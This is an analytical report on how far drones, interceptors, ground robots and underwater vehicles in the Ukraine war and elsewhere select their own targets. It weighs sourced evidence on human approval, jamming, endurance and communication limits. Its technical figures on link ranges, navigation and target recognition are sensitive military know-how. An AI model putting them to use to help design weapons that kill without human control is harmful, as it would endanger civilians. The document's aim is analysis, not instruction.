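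Rozouvan cites a Russian security source, quoted by the state news agency TASS, who describes a similar division. According to the source, most Ukrainian drones follow a pre-programmed route, but operators actively control some of those sent against high-value targets. An army may be more willing to use a pilot's time and a good link on an important target, and to rely on software for one truck among hundreds.

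### Who approves a Hornet strike

Many reports say that a person approves each Hornet strike, but several only repeat someone else's account. United24 Media cites the German newspaper BILD, which reported that the software highlights objects and an operator approves the selected targets before the drone attacks. Shumlianskyi describes similar prompts on the operator's screen. The wreckage that Russian specialists examined could show that the drone had a camera and a computer, but probably not who made the decision to strike.

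The best first-hand account is The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an interview with an anonymous officer who helps run drone operations for the First Azov Corps of Ukraine's National Guard. The corps began using modified Hornets in combat in early 2026. It sends drones to a stretch of road in what the officer calls "hunting mode", with a list of the vehicle types that intelligence staff consider most important. Software and the operator both help select targets.

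The officer said the software could recognise a target and attack it without an operator, but that the corps' policy reserves the decision for the operator. The officer also said that a person "usually" makes the final decision and that the process can run without one "if necessary", so the policy appears to allow exceptions. The corps has an interest in appearing careful, and outsiders can't check how often it makes exceptions.

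Other evidence supports the officer's account of what the drone can do. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says that a Hornet can select a truck or an armoured vehicle after losing contact with its pilot, though he adds that the precise role of AI in the drone remains unclear. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence also says that software on middle-strike drones identifies targets in the final phase of flight, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026).

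The Azov officer's account of what operators do in practice agrees with the government's position, reported by Pavlov and Hunder, that a human must make any decision to strike. If both are accurate, the person stays in the loop because of a rule, which the army could change without changing the drone. A Hornet that chose its own target after losing contact would be an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, whatever its operator had intended at launch.

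It also matters how well the pilot can judge a target before approving it. A soldier quoted by Radio Svoboda in October 2026 praised AI for spotting a target a kilometre away and drawing a box around it when the pilot might not see it at all. A pilot who approves that box is trusting the software to have identified the target correctly. If a Hornet first highlights a truck at 500 metres, its operator has 15 to 18 seconds at cruising speed before the drone reaches it. The drone could circle for a second look, but that uses energy and gives the people below more time to notice it.

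### Interceptors and speed

Ukraine also uses terminal guidance on interceptors, small drones that destroy other drones in the air. Interceptors accounted for about 30 percent of the Russian drones Ukraine destroyed by the end of winter 2026, according to an air force commander quoted in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026). For these weapons, speed can justify onboard steering even if nobody is jamming the link.

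One example is the LITAVR, an interceptor that flies at up to 300 kilometres an hour. Censor.NET's *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works on LITAVR* (2026) describes how the system highlights a target up to 2 kilometres away, the operator confirms it by eye and presses a button, and the interceptor then steers itself. The operator can still control the thrust and detonate the drone remotely, so they can stop the attack while the link works.

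An ordinary Shahed-type drone flies at roughly 180 kilometres an hour. A LITAVR that locks on from 2 kilometres away reaches it in a minute from behind, or in 15 seconds head-on. Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 drones reach 500 to 600 kilometres an hour, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*. A LITAVR approaching one head-on would close that distance in 8 or 9 seconds, and the gap would shrink by more than 110 metres during half a second of video delay and human reaction.

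If the interceptor misses a jet, it can't catch up to try again, because the jet is faster. Another Ukrainian interceptor, the Zorelit v4, has a stated top speed of more than 320 kilometres an hour (Janes, 2026) and would have the same problem. The crew gets one pass at the jet, and a person steering by hand is unlikely to hit it.

In *Next-generation interceptors* (June 2026), Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced a system that automates 95 percent of an interception, from launch to impact. The system had passed tests in combat in the Kharkiv region. The ministry does not say how it calculated the 95 percent. The operator follows the targets, selects one and gives the command to engage. The software then flies the interceptor to the target, recognises the enemy drone and destroys it.

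That gives the software more to do than on a typical FPV drone, because it also has to find the chosen target again when the interceptor arrives. An attack drone has no one on board, so a mistake about its legal status is less likely than with a person on a road. The interceptor could still hit a friendly drone or a crewed aircraft, and falling debris could cause harm on the ground. Even so, an army can reasonably accept more automation against drones than against people.

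### What drove adoption

Jamming was probably the first reason to adopt terminal guidance on FPV drones. The official who gave Reuters its 2024 figures called jamming the main problem. Mex said that a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a tank would have been impossible without guidance. In an account by Chivers, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Russian jammers stopped two ordinary drones on their way to a suspected enemy drone team, and the unit then sent a Bumblebee. The headline of Valle (2026), *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, means that jamming is forcing AI drones into being in Ukraine. But according to a caption in the same article, pilots still fly the drones manually to the target, and full autonomy is hardly desirable for the military.

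These accounts suggest that a radio-controlled drone needs onboard steering for the last few hundred metres to hit a target inside a jammed area. But jamming alone doesn't require the software to choose the target, and the drone doesn't need to lock on from 2 kilometres away if the jammer reaches only 300 metres.

Operator skill explains much of the remaining demand. Reuters reported that new pilots hit about 10 percent of the time and typical units 30 to 50 percent, although both faced jamming. If guidance really raised the rate to 75 percent, nearly half of a beginner's gain would only match what an experienced unit already achieves. Skilled pilots may also avoid jamming better, so the effects of skill and jamming may overlap. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, a considerable advantage for an army short of people.

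Low cost allowed terminal guidance to spread, but it doesn't seem to have been the original reason for adding it. The LITAVR's maker added guidance in March 2026 without raising the price of 83,000 hryvnias, or about $1,900, and accepted a smaller profit. At such a low cost, a manufacturer can fit guidance to every drone, including those that will fly where the link works well. Pilots of those drones can then hand over the steering for convenience.

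Jamming seems to matter less for the Hornet. The Azov officer estimated that electronic warfare makes up about 10 percent of Russia's efforts against drones, alongside nets, interceptors and soldiers with shotguns. That share may be small because satellite links and onboard guidance have made jamming less effective, so jamming may still have been important when Ukraine adopted the system. But the officer also said that AI helps with navigation and identifying targets, and lets a unit launch several drones at once.

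The corps wants to keep operator approval, but launching several drones at once makes that harder. If three Hornets each find a truck within the same 15 seconds, one operator has five seconds for each decision. The corps could add operators, space out the launches, let some drones pass their targets, or let the software decide. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reported in September that the technology could not yet fully replace an operator. But *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could take the lead in battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

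## Loitering munitions and drones that select their own targets

Terminal guidance works only if a person can see the target area shortly before impact. A weapon that flies for an hour beyond the reach of a reliable link may arrive after its target has left. A truck driving at 50 kilometres an hour can be up to 25 kilometres away after half an hour. The crew may also have launched the weapon without a particular target in mind. An army can limit such a weapon to fixed targets, find a way to keep the link, or let software choose what to hit.

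### Harpy and Harop

Israel's Harpy loitering munition has used software to select its own targets since the early 1990s. Israel Aerospace Industries designed it to destroy air-defence radars. Before launch, the crew sets the area to search and the types of radar to attack. The Harpy flies there, circles, and dives at the source if it detects a matching signal. Nobody approves the attack, and the crew may not know beforehand whether the area contains a radar.

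In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write the American policy on autonomous weapons, compares the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radar signals. The HARM flies for only about four and a half minutes, so a pilot must know of a particular radar before firing. The Harpy can fly for more than two and a half hours and cover about 500 kilometres. Scharre classifies only the Harpy as fully autonomous, because its endurance lets a crew launch it against an area instead of a known radar.

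The Harpy needs little computing power because a radar transmits a strong and distinctive signal. A few numbers describe each pulse, such as its frequency, its length and the time since the last one. If a radar sends 1,000 pulses a second and the receiver records four numbers for each, the software has 4,000 numbers a second to process. A modest colour video, 640 by 640 pixels at 30 images a second, produces about 37 million numbers a second. The software can also compare a pulse pattern directly with a stored list, which is harder to do with images of a truck because a truck looks different from every angle.

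A matching signal shows what type of radar is transmitting, but not who is standing beside it or whether it is on a hospital roof. Still, air-defence radars are nearly always military, so this simple rule probably causes fewer mistakes than a rule for attacking trucks would.

The same company's later Harop has a camera and a two-way link, and can stay in the air for up to nine hours. An operator watches the video, chooses the target and can call off the dive. Some descriptions also include a radar-homing mode like the Harpy's, but the manufacturer sells the Harop mainly as a weapon with a person in the loop.

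Even so, the operator may lose contact before impact. The manufacturer gives a link range of about 200 kilometres. At that distance from a 10-metre mast, the Harop drops below the radio horizon at a height of about 2,060 metres. If it dives at 100 metres a second, the operator cannot stop it for about the last 20 seconds, unless a relay aircraft keeps it in contact. At 50 kilometres, contact is lost for less than a second.

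### Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that a drone hunted people by itself comes from *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), which accompanied the UN panel's final report to the Security Council. The report describes fighting in 2020 between forces of the UN-recognised government and fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft, or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, had hunted down retreating fighters and supply convoys. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons could attack without a data connection to their operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

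The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that one soldier can carry and that can fly for about 30 minutes. It has manual and autonomous modes. The panel did not establish which mode the drones used in particular attacks, or whether any of them had selected and killed someone. Its account groups the Kargu-2 with larger aircraft that operators fly remotely.

Later assessments did not settle the question. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone researcher, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in May 2021 that the UN report strongly implied but did not state that autonomous weapons had caused casualties. The following month, the chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, told Nikkei Asia that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had an obvious interest in denying the story, but also in advertising the drone's autonomy to buyers.

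Jamming doesn't obviously explain an autonomous attack in this case either. The panel reported that a Turkish jamming system had neutralised drones on Haftar's side, so the forces using the Kargu-2 were doing much of the jamming themselves.

### Tracing the V2U claim

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War described a Russian drone that had a range of up to 80 kilometres and flew in groups of two to six. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in several parts of the front. The drone reportedly detected, classified and selected targets by itself, without needing an operator to authorise the strike. The institute did not name the drone, but the description matches that of the V2U in Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

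The institute's sources are Ukrainian. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert known as "Flash" who works closely with the Ukrainian military, reported the group flights on Telegram. The institute cites Defense Express, a Ukrainian defence news site, for the claim that no operator approves the strike. Long War Journal attributes the number of daily launches to Beskrestnov, who had inspected captured V2Us. Beskrestnov has also estimated the range at 40 to 60 kilometres, so 80 kilometres is the highest estimate for the battery-powered version. A petrol version can reportedly fly more than 100 kilometres.

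The launch figure amounts to roughly 900 to 1,500 a month, which is surprisingly high for a drone in testing. By comparison, Russia reportedly launched about 400 Lancets in September 2025, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

A week after the institute's report, Ukraine's military intelligence agency (HUR or GUR) published its own examination of the V2U, saying that the drone could search for and select targets using AI. The agency is not a neutral source, since Ukraine is a party to the war. It did not address whether the drones cooperate in a swarm.

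The V2Us of that time also had a modem and a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile provider, through which an operator could fly the drone by live video. In May 2025, Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us had attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region. The drones had apparently detected vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market, then formed a circle and dived. He said the colours painted on their wings helped them recognise one another. However, an operator could have been guiding them over the mobile link.

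CSIS describes this as a case of drones abandoning a planned mission and choosing new targets themselves. But it also reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July still had modems, so a person could have directed the attack in May. Long War Journal says more cautiously that if the targets were civilian and the drones chose them, the software may have confused civilian and military objects, or its developers may have programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as targets because soldiers often use them.

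The best evidence comes from V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in October and November 2025. According to CSIS, they had no modem or other means of external communication, so nobody could have selected their targets in flight. They might still have flown to preset coordinates, but they carried a camera, a computer capable of object recognition and reportedly a trained version of YOLOv5, a widely used program for finding objects in images. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat.

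Some details are less certain. CSIS says that the software recognises objects by contrast, shape and motion rather than by meaning, but YOLOv5 normally assigns each object to a class, such as "car" or "person". CSIS also acknowledges that coordination through painted wings is an inference from how the drones fly. Without a modem, the drone can't send pictures back, so its developers may have trouble learning what it attacked or why.

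Longer endurance gives a drone that selects its own targets more chances to misclassify a civilian vehicle. Suppose it detects one civilian vehicle per kilometre and misclassifies 1 percent of them as military targets. After 10 kilometres without finding a real target, there is about a 10 percent chance that it has marked at least one civilian vehicle for attack. After 100 kilometres, the chance is about 63 percent. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they won't be if the software always misclassifies the same model of van.

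### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

Newer evidence concerns a different Russian drone, the Molniya. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation that drew on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.

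Investigators who examined the wreckage found cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, so nobody could have redirected the drone. They also found an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer, which costs a few hundred dollars. Its contents weren't encrypted, and they included the terrain images that the drone used to navigate and code that, the investigators said, showed which kinds of object it had been trained to attack. That code is the main evidence that the drone could select a target.

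According to Meduza, a person probably programmed the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and the software then looked for something to hit there, such as propane tanks. The headline calls the drone "fully autonomous", but a person seems to have chosen the site, so it is debatable whether the software selected a new target or only an aim point within the old one. The software would much more clearly be selecting its own target if it were free to attack any fuel tank in the city.

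The public can't check all of this evidence. The reporters saw two wrecked drones with Nvidia modules, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. But Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the attack and said Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May.

It is also unclear whether these were the first such deaths. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) calls them the first that Ukraine has documented. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) also reports the attack as fully autonomous. But CSIS refers to earlier civilian casualties from the V2U. If the drones at Velykyi Burluk chose their own targets and killed anyone, those deaths came more than a year earlier.

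Ukraine has also tested drones that choose their own targets. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), a Ukrainian manufacturer told *New Scientist* that two years earlier, ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and had killed two Russian soldiers. The manufacturer described it as a one-off test, and the account depends on its word. Meduza reports that Ukraine is also testing such drones in Russian-occupied Crimea, where no deaths from them had been reported by August 2026.

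### A carrier drone with a 300-kilometre reach

Ukraine's GOGOL-M is a carrier aircraft that can release two FPV attack drones. In May 2025, the startup that developed it said the aircraft had flown its first autonomous missions against Russian targets in a trial. Three days later, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital transformation minister, announced a carrier that could find and strike targets by itself up to 300 kilometres away. He listed aircraft, air defences and critical infrastructure as possible targets.

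These claims come from a company seeking buyers and a minister promoting Ukrainian industry. The Institute for the Study of War wrote that the effectiveness and degree of autonomy of such carriers were unclear while they were still being tested, and little public evidence from 2026 clarifies either. A successful flight would show that the carrier could navigate and release its drones, but not that the drones had chosen their own targets.

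Fedorov said the carrier could return for another mission if it operated within 100 kilometres. At 300 kilometres, the army therefore loses the carrier as well as the two attack drones.

The distance is also too great for an ordinary radio link. To stay in sight of a 10-metre mast 300 kilometres away, the carrier would have to fly at about 4,850 metres, and its attack drones would lose contact with the mast long before they reached the ground. But the carrier could relay their signals to an operator over a satellite link like the Hornet's. Many of the targets Fedorov named also stay in known places, so a person could choose an airfield before launch without knowing exactly where each aircraft would be parked.

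### Finding the way and choosing a target

Russia's Geran drones, derived from the Iranian Shahed, show why navigation and target selection need separate names. NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* reported in October 2026 that both models could now navigate by camera. Before launch, the crew loads pictures of the ground along the route. In flight, the computer compares them with the camera's view to work out the drone's position and correct its course. Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that ordinary Google images were good enough for basic navigation.

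The system, called Susanin, makes up for a weakness in inertial navigation, which calculates position from measured movements. A small, constant error in measured acceleration causes a position error that grows with the square of time. If the sensor is wrong by a thousandth of a metre per second squared, the calculated position is off by about 45 metres after 5 minutes and 180 metres after 10. Susanin corrects this error without satellite signals by comparing pictures of the ground.

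*Geran-5 K5-K and Russia's Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) describes a new jet-powered drone that can fly 1,000 kilometres, which takes a little over two hours at its cruising speed of about 450 kilometres an hour. Russian sources claim that its Susanin navigation system guides it to within a few metres of its target. But darkness, fog and heavy rain make the system much less effective, and it finds few usable landmarks over water, snow or steppe. The drone then relies on inertial navigation until it reaches the next area with clear landmarks.

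To get around these limits, Russia is studying navigation by the Earth's magnetic field, which would not depend on daylight, Stanovych (2026) reports in *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*. Beskrestnov has warned that Ukraine may have to reconsider lighting its roads at night if camera-guided drones begin to attack in large numbers.

None of this requires the Geran to choose a target. Kryzhanivska says these drones are meant for specific targets, such as bridges, warehouses and communications facilities, which a person can select before launch. Better navigation will bring the drone to a chosen warehouse more accurately, but the drone will still go there if an ambulance has parked beside it.

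*Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (Molfar Intelligence Institute, 2026), a Ukrainian study of Russia's long-range autonomous weapons, notes that American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already matching images of the ground in the 1980s. People chose those missiles' targets in advance.

The same Gerans are also gaining better links to their operators. NV reports that Russia has begun to use mesh modems, which pass signals from one device to the next. Beskrestnov said hidden repeaters in Kyiv might be letting Russian operators change the drones' course during attacks. If so, Russia has been adding human control to some of its longest-range drones while making them less dependent on satellites.

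The same type of computer can perform different functions. In 2025, Tom's Hardware reported a Ukrainian official's claim that a Shahed variant called the MS001 used an Nvidia Jetson Orin to identify targets by itself. United24 Media quoted analysts who thought the same type of computer guided an AI-equipped Shahed's final approach. Without the software or a record of the attack, the Nvidia board doesn't show which account is right.

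### The systems compared

The table rates the evidence on whether a person or the weapon selects the target. That evidence may be weaker than the evidence that the weapon exists or flies as described.

| System | Endurance or range | Link in flight | Main sensor | Who selects the target | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | About 2.5 hours, 500 km | None needed | Radar receiver | Software, within an area and list set by the crew | Strong |
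| Harop | Up to 9 hours | Two-way video, to about 200 km | Camera | Operator in its usual mode | Strong |
| Kargu-2 in Libya | About 30 minutes | Radio, but reportedly able to attack without it | Camera | Disputed | Weak |
| V2U, early 2025 | 40–80 km, or over 100 km with petrol | Mobile-phone modem | Camera | Software or operator | Weak for any particular strike |
| V2U, late 2025 | Similar | None found | Camera | Probably software | Moderate, from Ukrainian examinations |
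| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Up to 80 km for the Molniya-2 | None found | Camera | A person chose the site and software probably chose the object | Moderate, with some wreckage shown to reporters |
| GOGOL-M | 300 km one way, 100 km if it returns | Unclear | Cameras | Software, according to official claims | Weak |
| Geran-5 K5-K | 1,000 km, a little over 2 hours | Mesh modem | Downward-facing camera for navigation | A person, usually before launch | Fairly strong |

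### Endurance, jamming or the commander's aim

Long endurance lets operators launch a weapon without a known target, but it doesn't determine whether a person or the weapon chooses one later. The Harop can stay up for more than three times as long as the Harpy, and an operator normally chooses its target. The Geran-5 flies for hours towards a target that someone has already picked. Despite their long flights, neither the Harop nor the Geran-5 is among the most autonomous weapons in the table.

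Jamming is a better explanation for the V2U's autonomy. *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI* (2025) reports that Ukrainian intelligence found only one GPS module on it and concluded that Russia had probably given up on satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming. Removing the modem also left no control signal to jam. But a drone without a link can still fly to coordinates. It needs to select a target only if the target's position is unknown at launch, as with a moving truck or, for the Harpy, a radar that hasn't yet been switched on.

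The Molniya is the clearest sign that the method of control is a choice, because Russia has used several methods on the same family of drones. The mass-produced versions that CSIS describes have an operator and simple terminal guidance. A reconnaissance version reportedly uses Starlink, and another has a fibre-optic cable. The drones in Zaporizhzhia had no link to an operator. They all faced the same enemy's jamming, so jamming alone can't explain why only some of them had no operator.

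The attack on the petrol station seems especially unlikely to have required recognition software. Neither the station nor its propane tanks could move, so a planner could have given the drone their coordinates. The software might have corrected the last few metres of a navigation error, or Russia may have been testing the system on a convenient site. Letting software finish the attack also meant that a crew could send six drones without six pilots.

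Such a drone can be cheap. CSIS puts the original Molniya at about $300, so even with an Nvidia computer the basic aircraft might cost less than $1,000. An army that wants to attack many targets at once and accepts a high rate of error might therefore want software to select targets even where it could keep a link. Russia seems willing to accept such errors, since CSIS reports that it has continued to develop the V2U despite civilian casualties.

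## Ground and underwater vehicles under the same limits

A small flying drone is short of energy, computing power and communications, so it is hard to tell which shortage matters most. A ground vehicle has more energy and more room for a computer, but terrain easily blocks its radio. An underwater vehicle can stay out for days or weeks with almost no communications link.

### Robots that can stand still

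A ground vehicle needs energy to move but very little to stay still. For example, a generic 300-kilogram robot with a 3-kilowatt-hour battery uses about 117 watt-hours per kilometre to drive on soft ground, if the ground resists its tracks with a force equal to a tenth of its weight and its motors and gears are 70 percent efficient. If its camera, radio and computer draw another 60 watts, the robot can drive about 23 kilometres at 5 kilometres an hour, or stand and watch a road for 50 hours. Stopping for an hour while the operator thinks shortens its driving range by about half a kilometre, whereas the example quadcopter can't stay in the air for 20 minutes.

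The computer is also much less of a burden, since one weighing 2 kilograms would add less than 1 percent to the energy this robot needs for driving. Slow software matters less too. The vision-language model tested by Liao and colleagues took 5.6 seconds to answer a question. The robot would cover only 8 metres in that time, and it can stop and wait for the answer.

In the summer of 2025, a Ukrainian robot with a heavy machine gun, the Droid TW 12.7, guarded an intersection for 45 days. Its operator was about 10 kilometres away, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). Charter97 (2026), citing the unit's commander, reports that a crew serviced the robot every two days. Each service took about four hours at first, and two after the unit bought extra batteries. If the robot was out of action during each service, servicing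 took up 4 to 8 percent of its time. The operator had no need to rush a shot because of the battery.

Enemy fire often stops these robots before their energy runs out. In active sectors they usually survive only three or four missions, according to InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026). Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026) reports that in November 2026, Russian drones defeated an assault by 28 armed robots unaccompanied by soldiers.

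### Who fires the gun

People remotely operated every machine in the all-robot attack near Lyptsi, which Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine military deploys dozens of ground robots, UAVs, FPV drones* dates to the beginning of December 2024. The Kyiv Independent, citing a Khartiia Brigade spokesperson, reported that surveillance drones supported the attack. The ground vehicles cleared mines and fired machine guns while FPV drones attacked from above. The surviving robots then returned behind Ukrainian lines.

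The brigade at Lyptsi may have used remote control because it had no alternative. A few months later, CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had barely begun to explore autonomous ground navigation. Lyptsi is therefore not evidence that Ukraine was holding back capable software.

By 2026, armed robots had much better software, but operators still decided when to fire. A Ukrainian officer told Il Post (*L'Ucraina sta mettendo migliaia di questi robot da guerra*, 2026) that each Droid has two operators, one to drive and one to control the weapon. The software detects Russian soldiers, aims at them and alerts the operator, who decides whether to shoot. The manufacturer's chief executive told UNITED24 Media that one mode reacts to anything that moves and another specifically detects people.

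DroneXL (2026) reported in March that every armed ground robot Ukraine had deployed needed an operator's permission to use lethal force. It called this a "deliberate ethical and legal boundary" and not a technical limit, but the two are hard to separate. According to eWeek's *Ukrainian War Robots, Drones Hit Front Lines, Testing Russia's Firepower*, a deputy battalion commander with the call sign Afghan told the BBC that an operator must decide because a robot could misidentify someone or attack a civilian. Better software would make such errors less likely, which would weaken this reason for requiring an operator.

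First-hand reporting supports these accounts. In The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, Reuters journalists describe a command centre where operators from NC13, a unit of Ukraine's Third Army Corps, fired a robot's machine gun at a line of trees while watching a black-and-white video feed. The unit counts more than 60 assaults and special operations with robots in nine months, according to Tucha (2026) in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*. One visit can't show how all of those operations worked, but nothing in the accounts suggests that the robots chose whom to shoot.

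According to the Milwaukee Independent, the Third Army Corps has unveiled a robotic air-defence system that can track and engage aerial targets autonomously. As with interceptor drones, a fast target leaves a person less time to act, and an attack drone has nobody on board. The corps can therefore use software to fire at drones while its operators control the guns that fire at people.

A shortage of soldiers may put more pressure on this arrangement than battery life does. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that remotely operated robots do not greatly reduce the number of people an army needs. If each robot needs two operators around the clock, in eight-hour shifts, 1,000 armed robots require 6,000 operators. Il Post reports that Ukraine ordered 25,000 ground robots of all kinds for the first half of 2026 and another 25,000 for the second. Ukraine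 therefore has a strong reason to want one person to supervise several robots.

### Links and navigation on the ground

A ground robot's antenna is so close to the ground that it receives a weak signal even without jamming. Part of the signal travels directly to the robot and part bounces off the ground, and the two parts nearly cancel. If a 10-metre mast transmits at 2.4 gigahertz, a common drone frequency, to a robot 10 kilometres away across flat ground with its antenna one metre up, the robot receives only about 1 percent of the power it would receive in free space. Bushes and buildings weaken the signal further.

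A large robot can carry equipment to get around this problem. A 1-kilogram satellite terminal adds little to the weight of the 300-kilogram robot, but its 30-watt power draw cuts the time the robot can watch a road from 50 hours to 33. More energy can therefore allow more supervision, the reverse of a short battery's effect on a drone. Noone (2026) reports in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* that Starlink lets operators stay connected to ground robots for much longer than ordinary radio does.

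That link also depends on the American government. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones with Starlink terminals began to lose their connections above 160 kilometres an hour, and the next day above 60 to 80, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). The limit rose a day later. Sources cited by Western media blamed the Trump administration. A Hornet at its normal cruising speed would have exceeded the lower limit, but a slow ground robot would not. A complete shutdown would affect both. Noone suggests that making ground robots fully autonomous could be one answer if Russia and China found a cheaper way to block Starlink. Robert Tollast, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute whom Noone interviewed, expects the Ukrainians to work hard on this and probably solve it on a large scale.

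So far, developers have mostly tried to automate the driving. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026) describes a test in which a robot from the Khartiia corps drove itself along 93 percent of a 20-kilometre supply route. Another system had first scanned the route with lasers to make a three-dimensional map. The robot then used its cameras to detect the road, its edges and obstacles. An operator could change the route and the speed, and took over for 1.4 kilometres. The battalion's commander said the operator had become a dispatcher instead of a driver.

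The test route was probably an easy one. InternetUA, citing an interview with the same commander, reports that AI can currently handle an average of only 20 to 30 percent of typical routes because of difficult terrain and obstacles. An aircraft can fly over a ditch, but a ground robot has to determine whether it can cross. Tall grass may look like a solid obstacle and a puddle may hide a deep hole, and a fast computer doesn't solve this if its software misclassifies the ground.

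Progress may be quick. Katola (2026) reported on 2 December, in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, that the manufacturer Tencore claimed to have completed the first operation of its kind. Tencore had an interest in promoting its product, and in November it had called an earlier mission only "maybe" the world's first. The Khartiia unit hopes that one operator will eventually run a group of supply and combat robots. That operator could still approve every shot but would have less time for each.

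### Radio, light and sound under water

Seawater conducts electricity, so it quickly absorbs radio waves. A wave's strength falls to 37 percent of its original value over a distance, in metres, of about:

δ = 250/√f

Here f is the frequency in hertz. At 1 megahertz the distance is 25 centimetres, and at 10 kilohertz it is 2.5 metres. Navies can reach shallow submarines with very low frequencies, but these require enormous antennas on land and carry too little data for video. Blue-green light can carry video, but usually over no more than tens of metres.

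Sound travels much farther, at about 1,500 metres a second. The next table assumes good conditions and a still picture compressed to 20 kilobytes.

| Distance | Delay each way | Plausible data rate | Time for the picture to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0.7 s | 20 kilobits a second | 9 s |
| 10 km | 6.7 s | 4 kilobits a second | 47 s |
| 100 km | 67 s | 0.1 kilobits a second | 28 min |

A modest video stream needs about 500 times the data rate available underwater at a range of 10 kilometres. An operator at that distance could receive a picture and send back a short command in just under a minute, but couldn't watch an attack live. A bigger battery could power a louder transmitter, but wouldn't reduce the delay caused by the speed of sound. Transmitting would also reveal the vehicle to anyone listening.

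A cable can keep an underwater weapon under human control over shorter distances. Submarines have guided torpedoes through trailing wires for decades, much as pilots in Ukraine steer fibre-optic drones. A vehicle on a patrol of several thousand kilometres can't trail a cable that far, so it has to navigate by itself for most of the journey.

An underwater vehicle can come up and raise an antenna to ask for instructions. If that takes 15 minutes, a ship sailing at 28 kilometres an hour moves 7 kilometres in the meantime. This delay matters little for a moored ship or a pipeline, but approval to attack a moving ship could be out of date before the vehicle dives again.

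Investigators may also struggle to reconstruct what happened. Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that autonomous weapons with little or no connection may leave few operator logs or video feeds. A submerged vehicle can record its own sensor data, but nobody can examine the recording if the vehicle is lost.

### How electronics shorten an underwater journey

Engineers use the term hotel load for the power a vehicle uses on everything except propulsion, including sensors, computers and communications. An underwater vehicle can float without using power, so it needs no equivalent of the power a quadcopter spends on hovering. It does have to overcome drag, and the power for that rises with the cube of its speed. If H is the hotel load, v the speed and k a constant that depends mainly on the hull and propeller, the total power is:

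P = H + kv³

A vehicle with stored energy E can travel for a time E/P, so its range is:

R = Ev/(H + kv³)

If the vehicle goes too slowly, the electronics use up the battery before it gets far. If it goes too fast, drag uses up the battery instead. The longest range comes where the derivative of R with respect to v is zero, which requires H + kv³ = 3kv³, or:

kv³ = H/2

At that speed, the hotel load uses two-thirds of the energy and propulsion uses one-third.

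Suppose a vehicle stores 100 kilowatt-hours and has a hotel load of 300 watts, and k is 150 when speed is in metres a second. Its best speed is 1 metre a second, and at that speed it can travel 800 kilometres in a little over nine days. The table shows how these figures change with the hotel load, assuming the vehicle always travels at the best speed for that load.

| Hotel load | Best speed | Time under way | Range |
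|---|---|---|---|
| 150 W | 0.79 m/s | 18.5 days | 1,270 km |
| 300 W | 1.00 m/s | 9.3 days | 800 km |
| 350 W | 1.05 m/s | 7.9 days | 722 km |
| 600 W | 1.26 m/s | 4.6 days | 504 km |

Adding a 50-watt computer shortens the journey by 78 kilometres. Halving the hotel load adds 470 kilometres, so a designer has good reason to switch off sensors or use simpler software.

At its best speed, this vehicle uses about 450 watts, almost the same as the example quadcopter. A 10-watt computer would therefore reduce the underwater vehicle's range and the quadcopter's endurance by about 2 percent each. But switching off the quadcopter's electronics gains very little because it uses nearly all its power to stay in the air, whereas the underwater vehicle's electronics use more power than anything else on board.

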